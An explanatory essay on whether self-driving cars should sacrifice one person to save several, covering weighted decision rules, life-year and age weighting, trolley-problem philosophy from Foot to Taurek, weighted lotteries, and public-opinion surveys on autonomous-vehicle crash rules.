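# Whether an AI system should sacrifice one person to save several, and whether age or social value may count

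## How a machine that maximises welfare would choose between lives

When an automated system can save some people but not all of them, its design has to determine who lives. This problem belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines should act where people's interests are at stake, but most of the questions behind it are older. Hospitals have long rationed scarce treatment, and philosophers have long argued over whether the right action is simply the one with the best results. An engineer who programs a self-driving car for an unavoidable crash has to decide in code, well in advance, whom the car should save.

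One answer is to build the machine to maximise aggregate welfare, the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Under equal weighting, which counts every life the same, the machine will let one person die when that saves several. Attribute weighting counts some lives more than others because of a feature such as age, intelligence or occupation. If the difference in weight is large enough, the machine will let several people die to save one.

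In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, which it would have to learn from human behaviour. One open problem he lists is how the machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. Better learning would not solve this, because a machine that had learned perfectly that a passenger and a pedestrian both want to live would still need some way of adding up their preferences.

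### The decision rule

For each available action, take every person whom the action might kill, and multiply what that person would lose by the probability of the loss and by the person's weight. Add up the results, and take the action with the smallest total. In symbols, the total for action *a* is

L(a) = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(a) × ℓᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of person *i*, pᵢ(a) is the probability that the action kills that person, and ℓᵢ is the size of the loss. If every death counts as the same loss, ℓᵢ is 1 for everyone and drops out.

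*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) works through a rule of this form for an imagined dial on which a passenger sets how much their own life counts against a stranger's. The two weights add up to 1, so a setting of 0.6 for the passenger leaves 0.4 for the stranger, and the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. Suppose that swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, while driving on would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for driving on, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk falls to 0.7, the weighted risk of driving on falls to 0.28 and the car drives on. With equal weights it would still swerve, because the pedestrian's risk would still be higher than the passenger's.

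The machine accounts for the number of people by adding up the expected harm to each. In another of their cases, the car can drive on, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. If every life has equal weight, driving on causes 0.9 expected deaths and swerving causes 1.8, so the car drives on.

### One passenger, three pedestrians

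Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger, aged 30, or three pedestrians, each aged 75. If it is programmed to save the most lives, it kills the passenger. If it is programmed to save the most life-years, the years a person can be expected to live if saved, it kills the pedestrians, because the passenger would lose about 50 years and the pedestrians about 12 each, or 36 in total.

Current figures support this. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts the average remaining life at 50.3 years for a 30-year-old and 12.5 for a 75-year-old, so one 30-year-old has more expected years left than three 75-year-olds combined, who have 37.5. These figures come from a period life table, which applies the death rates of 2024 at every age to an imaginary group of people. It therefore leaves out any later progress in medicine, and its averages may fit a particular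 passenger badly. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on 2023 death rates, gives 47.5 years for a man and 52.1 for a woman at age 30, and 11.4 and 13.1 at age 75. With three pedestrians, no combination of sexes changes the outcome.

With a fourth pedestrian, or a finer breakdown of the population, the result is much less stable. These totals use the 2024 averages:

| Passenger, aged 30 | Pedestrians, aged 75 | Passenger's years | Pedestrians' years | Who dies |
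|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any American | Three, any Americans | 50.3 | 37.5 | Pedestrians |
| Any American | Four, any Americans | 50.3 | 50.0 | Pedestrians, by a third of a year |
| Man | Four women | 48.1 | 52.8 | Passenger |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | Three Asian Americans | 43.8 | 46.2 | Passenger |

The last row casts doubt on the idea that life-years are a neutral measure. If a machine used the most detailed life table available, race would determine who dies in some crashes, even though nobody had given the machine a weight for race. Its designers could use the overall average for each age instead, but they would give up some accuracy about welfare for fairness, and a rule that only maximises welfare gives them no reason to do that.

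The break-even weight is the weight at which a system would be indifferent between saving one person and saving several others. Suppose each of three pedestrians has a weight of 1, the passenger has a weight of *w*, and every death is the same loss before weighting. Killing the passenger is then a loss of *w* and killing the pedestrians is a loss of 3, so the two are equal when *w* = 3. On the dial that Contissa and colleagues describe, this is a setting of 0.75 for the passenger against 0.25 for the pedestrians. Counting life-years in effect gives the passenger a weight of 50.3 ÷ 12.5, or about 4, which is above 3, so the passenger lives. With four pedestrians the break-even weight rises to 4, which explains the near-tie in that case.

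The break-even weight also depends on how likely each death is. If an action would kill the one person with probability *p*, and the alternative would kill each of *n* others with probability *q*, the break-even weight is *nq* ÷ *p*. A swerve that gives the passenger an even chance of surviving, rather than certain death, raises it from 3 to 6. Contissa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the passenger values their own life at 99 times a stranger's. Swerving carries a 2% risk of killing the passenger, and driving on will certainly kill one person. Because 99 exceeds the break-even weight of 50, the car drives on and kills someone, even though swerving would most probably have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should excuse such a lopsided setting, and leave it to regulators and courts to decide how much selfishness is too much.

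Adding losses together is open to dispute. Contissa and colleagues compare their rule with one from the philosopher Derek Leben, who draws on John Rawls's idea that institutions should favour whoever is worst off. Leben's rule picks the action under which the worst-off person loses least. If every death counts the same, the worst loss in the passenger example is one life either way, and a tie-break that compares the second-worst-off person then spares the three pedestrians. If years count, the worst loss is the passenger's 50, so the car kills the pedestrians however many there are. The summing rule would at least spare them if there were enough of them.

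### What "altruistic" leaves open

Russell notes that a robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own, and it is tempting to call a machine of that kind purely altruistic and suppose that the matter ends there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes altruistic behaviour as springing from a desire to benefit someone other than oneself for that person's sake. This settles whose good counts, since the machine's own good stays out of the sum. It does not settle how much each person counts, because the passenger and the pedestrians are all "others" to the car. (The dial has an "altruistic" mode too, in which the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. There the altruism is the passenger's.)

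Impartiality alone does not determine how to choose between lives. Utilitarians, who hold that the right action produces the most wellbeing, give everyone's good equal weight. The encyclopedia also describes a weaker reading, which requires only that the same rules apply to everybody. Its example is a lifeguard who can swim towards a small group that includes a friend or towards a larger group of strangers. Saving the friend passes the weaker test if any lifeguard in that position may do the same. A rule that surgeons count double would also pass, provided it held for every surgeon. Even the utilitarian reading does not settle whether to count lives or years of life, because equal weight can be given to each life or to each year.

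People who favour unequal weights have offered four reasons for them:

- Saving one person may bring a larger benefit than saving another, because that person has more years ahead or better health.
- Fairness over a whole lifetime may favour people who have so far had less of one.
- A person may be useful to others, as a nurse is in an epidemic, or as a parent is to children who would not otherwise exist.
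- Some people may have a higher moral status, so that their lives matter more in themselves, for instance because of their intelligence.

The first two favour the 30-year-old passenger on age alone. Usefulness depends on facts that no life table contains. One of the pedestrians may be a working doctor, and the passenger may do nothing for anyone. A claim of higher status is the hardest to check, because it doesn't depend on the favoured person gaining more from being alive or doing more good to others.

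### Killing and letting die

The decision rule has no term for how a death comes about. Common-sense morality distinguishes between killing someone and failing to save them, and philosophers disagree about whether it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thinks Jones is no better than Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

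Warren Quinn replied that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns what can justify a death. On his view, overriding the right not to be killed takes stronger reasons than overriding the right to be rescued. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they can be equally wicked even if killing is harder to justify than letting die. The distinction matters when there is a good reason for allowing or causing a death. For example, saving three people may justify letting one person die but not killing one.

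A designer could imitate this by giving each death the machine causes more weight than other deaths, say four times as much. The machine would then refuse to kill one person to save three, but would kill one to save five. Someone who thinks the prohibition is absolute will reject any such weight, however large.

Whether the distinction applies to the passenger example depends on how one describes driving straight on. Philippa Foot, whose runaway-trolley cases began much of this debate, held that the driver of a trolley chooses between killing one person and killing five. If the car's choice is like that, it kills somebody whether it swerves or drives straight on, and the distinction gives no reason to prefer either. Contissa and colleagues say the law may excuse a human driver who stays on course, because that driver merely fails to act. They deny this excuse to a programmer, who chose in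 advance when the car would swerve and when it would stay on course.

Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, thinks the human distinction does not carry over so directly, since nobody has quite the same relation to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Society may have to agree on conventions about whose act the car's behaviour is. She still keeps the constraint against doing harm. In her test case, a driverless car is rushing a patient to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian lies trapped. If the car stops, the patient dies; if it continues, it crushes the pedestrian. Woollard takes it as obvious that the car must stop. Under the decision rule with equal weights, the two options are tied. If there were a second patient in the car, or if the rule counted life-years and the patient were young and the pedestrian old, the car would drive over the pedestrian. This is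 a serious objection to the bare rule, and it arises even without an argument for counting some people more than others.

Her analysis is more favourable to the rule when the car is empty. People may often refuse to risk their lives for a stranger because their bodies are their own. An empty car has no comparable claim, so the law could reasonably require it to put itself at risk whenever that would reduce deaths. Medical rationing is different because a hospital that gives its last ventilator to one patient fails to save another but kills nobody. An argument that justifies a weight in rationing may therefore not justify it on the road.

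### Before and after the victim is known

One can judge a policy ex ante, before anyone knows who the victim will be, or ex post, once the victim is known. The ex ante view offers a simple argument for saving the greater number. In the earlier crash example, one pedestrian faces a 0.9 risk of death if the car drives on, and three passers-by face a 0.6 risk each if it swerves. Leben's rule makes the car swerve. Contissa and colleagues imagine a person who does not know which of the four he or she will be. That person's chance of dying is 0.9 ÷ 4, or 0.225, if the car drives on, and 1.8 ÷ 4, or 0.45, if it swerves, so any rational person would want it to drive on.

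The argument works because only survival is at stake there. In the passenger example, someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a 1 in 4 chance of dying if the car sacrifices the passenger, and a 3 in 4 chance if it sacrifices the pedestrians. But that person loses an average of 12.6 years under the first policy (a quarter of 50.3) and only 9.4 under the second (three quarters of 12.5). Not knowing who one will be removes bias, but it doesn't determine whether to care about surviving or about how long one survives.

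Ex ante and ex post judgement also disagree about known victims. Suppose a rescue service can either save one identified person from certain death or remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from each of 1,000 people, one of whom will otherwise die. Under the decision rule, the options are equal because each prevents one expected death. Judged ex ante, person by person, the identified victim has a much stronger complaint than anyone in the crowd. Tomi Francis objects that this gives known victims implausibly high priority over statistical ones. Francis also argues that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

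*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* defends giving some priority to the known victim. Contractualism holds that an action must be justifiable to each individual, and the paper argues that only actual people can supply the reasons this requires. The standpoint of someone known to exist therefore takes priority over one that may turn out to belong to nobody.

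Designers decide how much weight a car gives to each life before anyone knows who the victims will be. At that stage, a rule that favours the young can seem like a trade each person makes within their own life, accepting less protection in old age in return for more in youth. But when the car applies the rule, its sensors have detected three particular people aged 75, and any justification has to be one that could be given to them.

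## Should the car kill its one passenger to save several people?

Suppose now that the passenger and the three pedestrians are all 40 years old and strangers to one another, so that age gives no reason to prefer anyone. The car's brakes have failed. If it stays on the road it will kill the three pedestrians, and if it swerves into a concrete wall it will kill its passenger. If the decision rule gives each life equal weight, the car swerves. Many philosophers object that killing one person to save several is not always permissible, and a few deny that three deaths are worse than one.

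### The tram driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The runaway tram comes from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where one man is working. Anyone on the track he takes will die. Foot compares him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both could save five people by killing one, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at what the judge would do.

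One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a death one foresees, even where it would be wrong to aim at that death. The judge needs the innocent man to die, but the driver does not need the man on the track to die and would not go on to kill him if he survived. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 10*, still explains the case this way. Foot once accepted the doctrine but came to think it permits too much. For instance, it would be wrong to manufacture a gas that saves five hospital patients if the fumes will kill a sixth whom the staff cannot move, even though nobody aims at that death.

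Foot preferred to distinguish negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, from positive duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, would injure one man to help five others. A doctor may divide a scarce drug among five patients and let a sixth who needs the whole supply die, because he is weighing help against help. But he may not kill someone to make a serum from the body.

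In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) imagined that the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. A bystander who does nothing lets five die but kills nobody, so Foot's distinction counts against throwing the switch. Thomson nevertheless thought it permissible to throw it. She did not think it permissible for a surgeon to cut up a healthy visitor to supply organs for five patients, or for anyone to push a fat man off a footbridge so that his body stopped the trolley.

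Only the surgeon seems to use his victim, but Thomson doubted that this explains why he acts wrongly and the bystander does not. She tested the distinction by asking whether the rescue would still work if the victim vanished just beforehand. The bystander's would, because he could still turn the trolley onto the empty side track. But if the side track loops back to the main line, the trolley will reach the five anyway unless the one workman's body stops it. The bystander then needs the workman too, and Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track made the difference between right and wrong.

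Thomson argued that the bystander may turn the trolley because doing so makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, by means that do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Shoving a man off a footbridge fails the second condition because it wrongs him even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a workman's track does not wrong him if it misses. The surgeon fails the first condition because the organ failure that threatens his patients never threatens the visitor. Thomson admitted that it was unclear to her why redirecting a threat should have this special status.

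### Thomson's change of mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson concluded that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. She imagined a third track, on which the bystander is standing. Morality does not require anyone to die for five strangers, so the bystander may decline to turn the trolley onto that track. But someone who declines, she argued, may not kill the workman instead. Very few people would turn the trolley on themselves, and those who would not may not turn it on the workman in the ordinary two-track case either. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, identifies a separate argument that applies to the rare bystander who would die for the five: the workman has not consented to die for them, and doing nothing is permissible.

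In *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, Di Nucci tested whether the third track changes people's minds. Of the 45 people who saw the ordinary case first, 67% would throw the switch, compared with 39% of the 75 who had first considered sacrificing themselves. The figure was 56% among the 32 who had first seen a version with another stranger on the third track, but that group was too small to rule out that any third option would have had much the same effect.

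Thomson's argument has met strong objections. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, separates volunteering for a loss from imposing it. She thinks a person may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards someone else, even if they would never do so when it would bounce towards them. Someone who needs a life preserver to survive may keep it while five others drown, and someone with a spare may still throw it to the five and let a sixth drown. Shaver objects that Thomson infers what is wrong from what a person can decently claim a right to do. A president who dodged the draft when young may be in no position to send others to war, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it.

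Shaver adds that a bystander who feels disqualified could hand the switch to someone who would have been willing to die. A self-driving car comes close to being such a delegate. It has no life to lose, so nobody can accuse it of sparing itself at a stranger's expense. People could still accuse an engineer of this if she programs other people's cars to swerve and exempts her own, but she can answer them by riding in a car with the same program. The argument from consent still applies when the car steers itself, because the passenger has not volunteered to die.

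### Which case the car resembles

In Kamm's account of Thomson's 2008 article, a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people, and the driver can carry on, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. Thomson says that a driver who takes his hands off the wheel kills the five and cannot plausibly claim that he merely let them die. She never withdrew her view that a driver must turn, and she thinks that the driver, unlike the bystander, has a duty to kill himself if the alternative is killing five.

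When a driverless car's brakes fail, the car is in the driver's position. Its passenger isn't steering, so a duty that requires drivers to give up their own lives does not obviously apply to her. The closest match is Foot's tram case, changed so that the one man is sitting inside the tram instead of being on the side track.

Kamm objects to Foot and Thomson that even a driver may not kill the smaller number in just any way. He may not press a button that topples a man from a bridge to stop the trolley, or set off a bomb whose fragments will kill a bystander. The way the swerve kills the passenger therefore matters. An empty car would save the pedestrians just as well by hitting the wall, so the passenger's body plays no part in the rescue. The car less clearly meets Thomson's condition about rights, because it carries the passenger bodily into danger, which is a little like toppling her off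 a bridge. But she agreed to be carried, and anyone who gets into a car accepts that it may brake or swerve hard in an emergency, so the swerve seems closer to turning a trolley than to pushing a man.

The comparison changes if the car threatens nobody. Suppose a runaway bus is heading for three pedestrians, and a car parked at the roadside with a passenger asleep inside could pull out and block it, killing the passenger. The numbers are the same as before, and a car programmed only to minimise deaths would pull out. But if the car stays parked, it only fails to help, whereas pulling out exposes the passenger to a danger that would not otherwise have reached her. Foot's distinction and Thomson's earlier and later positions all count against pulling out. A rule for real cars would need to distinguish the danger the car itself creates from other dangers it could reduce.

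### Whether numbers count at all

Foot assumed that the doctor with the scarce drug should save the five. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that there is any such duty. He first imagined that David, the patient who needs the whole supply, owns the drug. David may take it without wronging anyone, since none of the five has a claim on it. Taurek argued that if David may put his own survival first, somebody else who owns the drug may take David's side. Liking David would not excuse that owner if five deaths were so much worse than one that everybody had to prevent them.

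Taurek has David answer "Worse for whom?" to the claim that five deaths are simply worse than one. Each death is worse for the person who dies, and no one loses five lives. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than one if all six were equally valuable, because their value to him adds up. But people matter to him because of what each of them stands to lose, and he thinks none of the five would lose more than David. If all six people were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people on one side. Sanders challenges this view in *Why the Numbers Should Sometimes Count* with a choice between saving one person in a capsule and saving the ten billion inhabitants of a planet.

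In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that David's permission is a permission to save *himself*. Most people think you may keep your arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. It does not follow that an outsider, who loses nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts that it does follow, but few people will agree. Likewise, even if a passenger at the wheel could put her own survival first, the car is an outsider and would be saving somebody else.

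Parfit also thought Taurek had misunderstood what adding up losses means. The claim is only that fifty people's headaches may together be as bad as one person's migraine, just as fifty headaches spread over one person's life may be. Nobody supposes that the headaches amount to a migraine. Parfit also wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He meant that saving the larger group follows from giving each person equal weight.

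Frances Kamm offered another reply in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), describe her thought experiment, in which Jim's headache begins whenever Joe's ends. The swap is worse for Jim and better for Joe, but someone who cares about both can still judge impersonally that things are no worse. The argument for saving more people uses this kind of judgment to treat Ann's death alone as just as bad as Carl's alone. The deaths of both Ann and Bob are worse than Ann's alone, because Bob is worse off and no one is better off. So the deaths of Ann and Bob are worse than Carl's.

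Taurek can resist the second step by saying that neither Ann's death nor Carl's is worse, without saying that they are *exactly* as bad. In that case, one cannot simply be substituted for the other. *Don't Count on Taurek* raises a different objection to his position, arguing that someone who ignores numbers will end up making inconsistent choices.

T. M. Scanlon tried to reach the same result without adding people's claims together. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he asks which principles no individual could reasonably reject. Suppose the car must kill either its passenger or one pedestrian, and the two have equally strong claims to be saved. Now suppose a second pedestrian would die with the first. If the car still treats the choice as a tie, she can complain that it is acting as if she were not there. The passenger has no matching complaint, because the first pedestrian's claim already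 balances his. The second pedestrian's claim therefore breaks the tie in favor of saving the two pedestrians.

Michael Otsuka objected that the second pedestrian's claim breaks the tie only when combined with the first pedestrian's. On its own, it would only tie with the passenger's, so Scanlon seems to be adding claims after all. Someone who favours a coin toss can also say that the car takes account of the second pedestrian by giving her the same chance as everyone else. The tie-breaking argument also covers fewer cases than Parfit's, because it needs two claims of roughly equal strength to balance. It gives no guidance if the passenger would die and each of the three pedestrians would only break a leg.

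### Lotteries weighted by group size

If the car always spares the larger group, a passenger travelling alone has no chance of being spared in any such crash. A weighted lottery gives her some chance while still favouring the group. With one passenger and three pedestrians, the car could draw one of the four people at random and spare that person, along with anyone else the same manoeuvre would save. Jens Timmermann defended a procedure of this kind in *The Individualist Lottery* (2004). The table compares it with the alternatives for this case.

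| Rule | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected deaths | Risk of death if equally likely to be any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 in 4 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 3 in 8 |
| Save the greater number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 4 |

The difference in average deaths between the two lotteries grows quickly with the size of the group. With one person against fifty, a coin toss leads to 25.5 deaths on average, while the weighted lottery leads to just under 2. The weighted lottery's average stays below 2 however large the group is.

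Parfit grants that there is some reason to give everyone a chance, but he thinks the extra deaths outweigh it. David is unlucky that his claim conflicts with five others, and drawing lots can only move that bad luck to someone else. The same could be said of a passenger whose car meets three pedestrians instead of one. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, takes a middle position: numbers matter, but a coin toss can still be right when the groups are nearly equal in size. This would suit a choice between 100 people and 101 better than a choice between one and three.

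### Choosing a rule before knowing one's place

The last column of the table shows the ex ante argument for saving the greater number, which gets stronger as the group gets larger. With *n* pedestrians, someone equally likely to be anyone in the crash has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of dying if the car spares the pedestrians and an *n*/(*n* + 1) chance if it protects its passenger. Because everyone in this case is 40, a person who cares about years of life has the same reason to save the greater number as one who cares only about surviving.

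Real people differ in how likely they are to be the passenger or a pedestrian. Let *c* be a person's yearly risk of being the passenger in such a crash, and *w* the risk of being one of the three pedestrians. If cars save the greater number, that person's yearly risk of death is *c*. If they protect the passenger, it is *w*. Each crash involves one passenger and three pedestrians, so for the average person *w* is three times *c*. Someone who walks as much as the average person but rides three times as much faces the same risk under either policy, and someone who rides more than that is safer if cars protect their passengers. Saving the greater number only benefits a person who never rides in cars, and only endangers one who goes everywhere by car.

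Defenders of the argument can ask frequent passengers to set aside what they know about their own habits. The calculation still holds, but the argument now relies on these passengers being impartial, not on everyone having a selfish reason to accept the bargain. Taurek disputes that impartiality means minimising deaths.

Taurek accepts a version of the bargain when people have actually made one. In his example, described in Pomona College's course notes *Do Numbers Count?* (2021), the residents of an island bought a rescue boat and set a policy for its use. The captain should follow a policy of sending it to the larger group if all the residents could expect to gain from that policy. The bargain fails when someone can see in advance that he will be on the losing side. Parfit discusses five people who want David to pay his share of a rescue service that would always save them before him. Taurek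 thinks the service should toss a coin if David pays. Parfit replies that the same reasoning would require a coin toss between five lives and David's umbrella, and that the five should pay David's share.

Parfit's solution could work for cars as long as the risks are small. Pedestrians who gain from the policy could in effect subsidise the insurance of someone who commutes alone past a crowded school every day. The solution works much less well if a particular passenger is almost certain to die, because no insurance discount makes up for that. That passenger has the stronger complaint that contractualists give to known victims.

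### The Survival Lottery

The ex ante argument also supports killing people when most of us would refuse to do it. John Harris's *The Survival Lottery* (1975) imagines a society that has perfected organ transplants. Two patients, Y and Z, will die unless they get new organs, and one healthy person could supply both. They propose giving everyone a lottery number. Whenever two or more patients need organs and nobody suitable has died naturally, a computer would pick a healthy donor at random, and doctors would kill the donor to save the patients. Y and Z answer the objection that this kills innocent people by saying that they are innocent too, and that doctors who could save them and refuse are responsible for their deaths.

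In Thomson's version, with five patients and one healthy visitor, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a 5 in 6 risk of dying if the surgeon does nothing and a 1 in 6 risk if he operates. The car's figures are 3 in 4 and 1 in 4. Anyone who thinks the calculation alone justifies the swerve should therefore find the case for the operation even stronger. Peter Singer pointed out that people have less reason to look after their health if a stranger's organs will always replace their own, an effect the figures leave out. Harris already wanted to exclude patients who had brought their illness on themselves. But most people would reject the scheme even without such side effects, so bad incentives cannot fully explain why they reject it.

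Thomson's two conditions offer a better way to distinguish the car from the organ lottery. Nothing threatens the healthy donor until the computer selects him, and the doctors save their patients by cutting into a body that he has a right to keep. The car with failed brakes already threatens everyone in front of it, and swerving doesn't require anything from the passenger's body. Someone can therefore accept the swerve and refuse the lottery, but only if they limit which deaths a system may cause to reduce the total. That limit rules out using the parked car to block the bus.

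### What the passenger can claim

Owning a car gives nobody the right to run people down with it, so a passenger who owns the car can't rely on a comparison with David, who may keep a drug that belongs to him. David only withholds help, and Taurek's argument depends on his violating no one's rights. Keeping the car on the road would violate the three pedestrians' right not to be killed by it.

The passenger might say that she paid the manufacturer to protect her. Taurek notes that a patient who had contracted in advance for the whole supply of a drug might have a special claim to it. A manufacturer can owe its customers things it does not owe strangers, such as better seat belts. But the pedestrians were not party to the sale, so it could not reduce what the manufacturer owes them. In Woollard's hospital case, the car must stop for one trapped pedestrian even though its patient will die.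 This suggests that the contract would not settle the choice in the passenger's favour even if only one pedestrian were at risk.

A self-driving car's maker owes a duty of care both to the passengers and to people outside the car. Thomson describes a trolley driver as responsible for his passengers and for anyone else his trolley might harm. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, cites a Mercedes representative who said the company's self-driving cars would put their owners' safety before that of others, such as pedestrians. Kirchmair objects that this puts a price on decisions about life and death.

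Consent could count against the passenger if she accepted the rule before setting off. Thomson rejected a similar argument about her track workmen. Nobody asks workmen taking the job whether they agree to die under a diverted trolley, and she thought it would be permissible to turn the trolley even if the six people were young children. Passengers could be asked to accept the rule, and an adult who reads it and rides anyway has given far clearer consent than any workman. The same is hardly true of a child in the back seat or of someone with no other way to reach a hospital. The pedestrians have agreed to nothing, and the passenger's journey has brought the danger to them.

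Kamm thinks that the one person on the side track may resist even a permissible diversion, by sending the trolley back if he can. On that view, a passenger could be right to grab the wheel even when the car is right to swerve. Designers would then have to decide whether to let passengers override the car. If the override worked, the rule would in practice become one that protects the passenger.

### A rule written in advance

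A human driver whose brakes fail has a fraction of a second to react. Kirchmair argues that such a reaction cannot be compared with a decision made calmly in advance, and that society has until now accepted the outcomes of such crashes as fate. He recounts that in 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler asked whether the law could punish a driver who cannot stop in time and must either carry on and kill whoever is ahead or steer to one side and kill somebody there. An engineer cannot get an answer from that debate, because a court may excuse several different reactions, but the engineer has to choose one.

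Although the engineer writes the rule early and is nowhere near the crash, she is more like a driver than a bystander, because whichever rule she writes, a car she helped to build will kill people. Compare a variation on Thomson's surgeon, in which he carelessly poisoned his five patients last autumn, so that if they die, he will have killed them. Thomson still thinks that he may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them. One explanation is that the poisoning is in the past, so he is now choosing between killing one person and failing to save five, not between killing one and killing five. An engineer who has not yet released the car is still choosing whom it will kill, which puts her closer to Foot's driver than to the surgeon.

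Programming a car in advance also means choosing how often it will kill its passenger by mistake. Suppose the sensors are unsure whether three shapes in the road are people. If the probability that they are is *s*, staying on the road causes 3*s* expected deaths and swerving causes 1, so a car that weights all lives equally kills its passenger whenever *s* is above 1 in 3. When *s* is 40%, there is a 60% chance that it kills its passenger to avoid hitting nobody. A driver who did this once would have made a tragic mistake, but an engineer who sets the threshold there has chosen to have cars repeat that mistake in exchange for fewer deaths overall.

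Kirchmair concludes that the law should set the rule. He thinks companies and private individuals may not make life-and-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. That exception might cover a passenger who grabs the wheel, but not a manufacturer or an owner who chose to put herself first when she bought the car. German law has been reluctant to weigh lives against one another at all, but Kirchmair thinks a state's duty to protect life may sometimes require it to do so. He argues that refusing to use a technical means of saving more people also lets people die, and needs to be justified too.

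## What people say the car should do

If legislators are to set the rule for such crashes, as Kirchmair proposes, they will want to know which rules people would accept. Psychologists have studied this question since 2015, first in small surveys and then in an online game with millions of players. Most people say the car should save the larger group. Whether they also want it to favour the young depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

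### The 2016 surveys

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of a total of 1,928 US residents, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85, but they expected real cars to score only 70.

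The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but a clear majority approved when it would save five or more.

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to call the sacrifice moral. Participants in the third survey imagined riding with another person, in one version a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying a car programmed to make that sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several programs. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 as a program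 to buy.

Participants showed little support for a legal requirement either. In the fifth survey, they were more willing to legally require algorithms than human drivers to make the sacrifice, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every version. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties.

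Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person is tempted to leave the cooperating to others. People are safest when they ride in cars that protect passengers and walk among cars that minimise deaths. If both kinds were on sale, few people would buy the cars that minimise deaths, and pedestrians would lose a protection that most buyers wanted them to have.

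Governments often solve such problems by regulation, for example by requiring vaccinations before children start school. But Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could lead to more deaths here by putting people off self-driving cars. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them, and a rule requiring the cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people would prevent another 5. If the rule delayed the switch to self-driving cars by a year, 900 more people would die, and the rule would take 180 years to save as many.

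That warning assumes that buyers care a great deal about the rule, but newer evidence casts some doubt on this. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between hypothetical cars that differed in price, accident risk, legal liability, how far buyers could personalise the algorithm, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. Overall, whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices. They cared much more about low accident risk and making manufacturers or software developers liable. The American participants had just pictured their own deaths in detail, which may have made the rule matter more to them than it would when buying a car.

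### How many passengers for one pedestrian

The American surveys mostly used lopsided numbers, such as one against ten. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) tested closer numbers with a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes. A rock falls in front of a car carrying up to five passengers. If the car drives on, the passengers die, and if it swerves, it kills up to five pedestrians crossing the other lane. When everyone was an adult of the same age, 78% of choices were to sacrifice the passengers. The figure fell to 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89% when they were children. Only 20% of respondents always saved the larger group when the groups differed in size.

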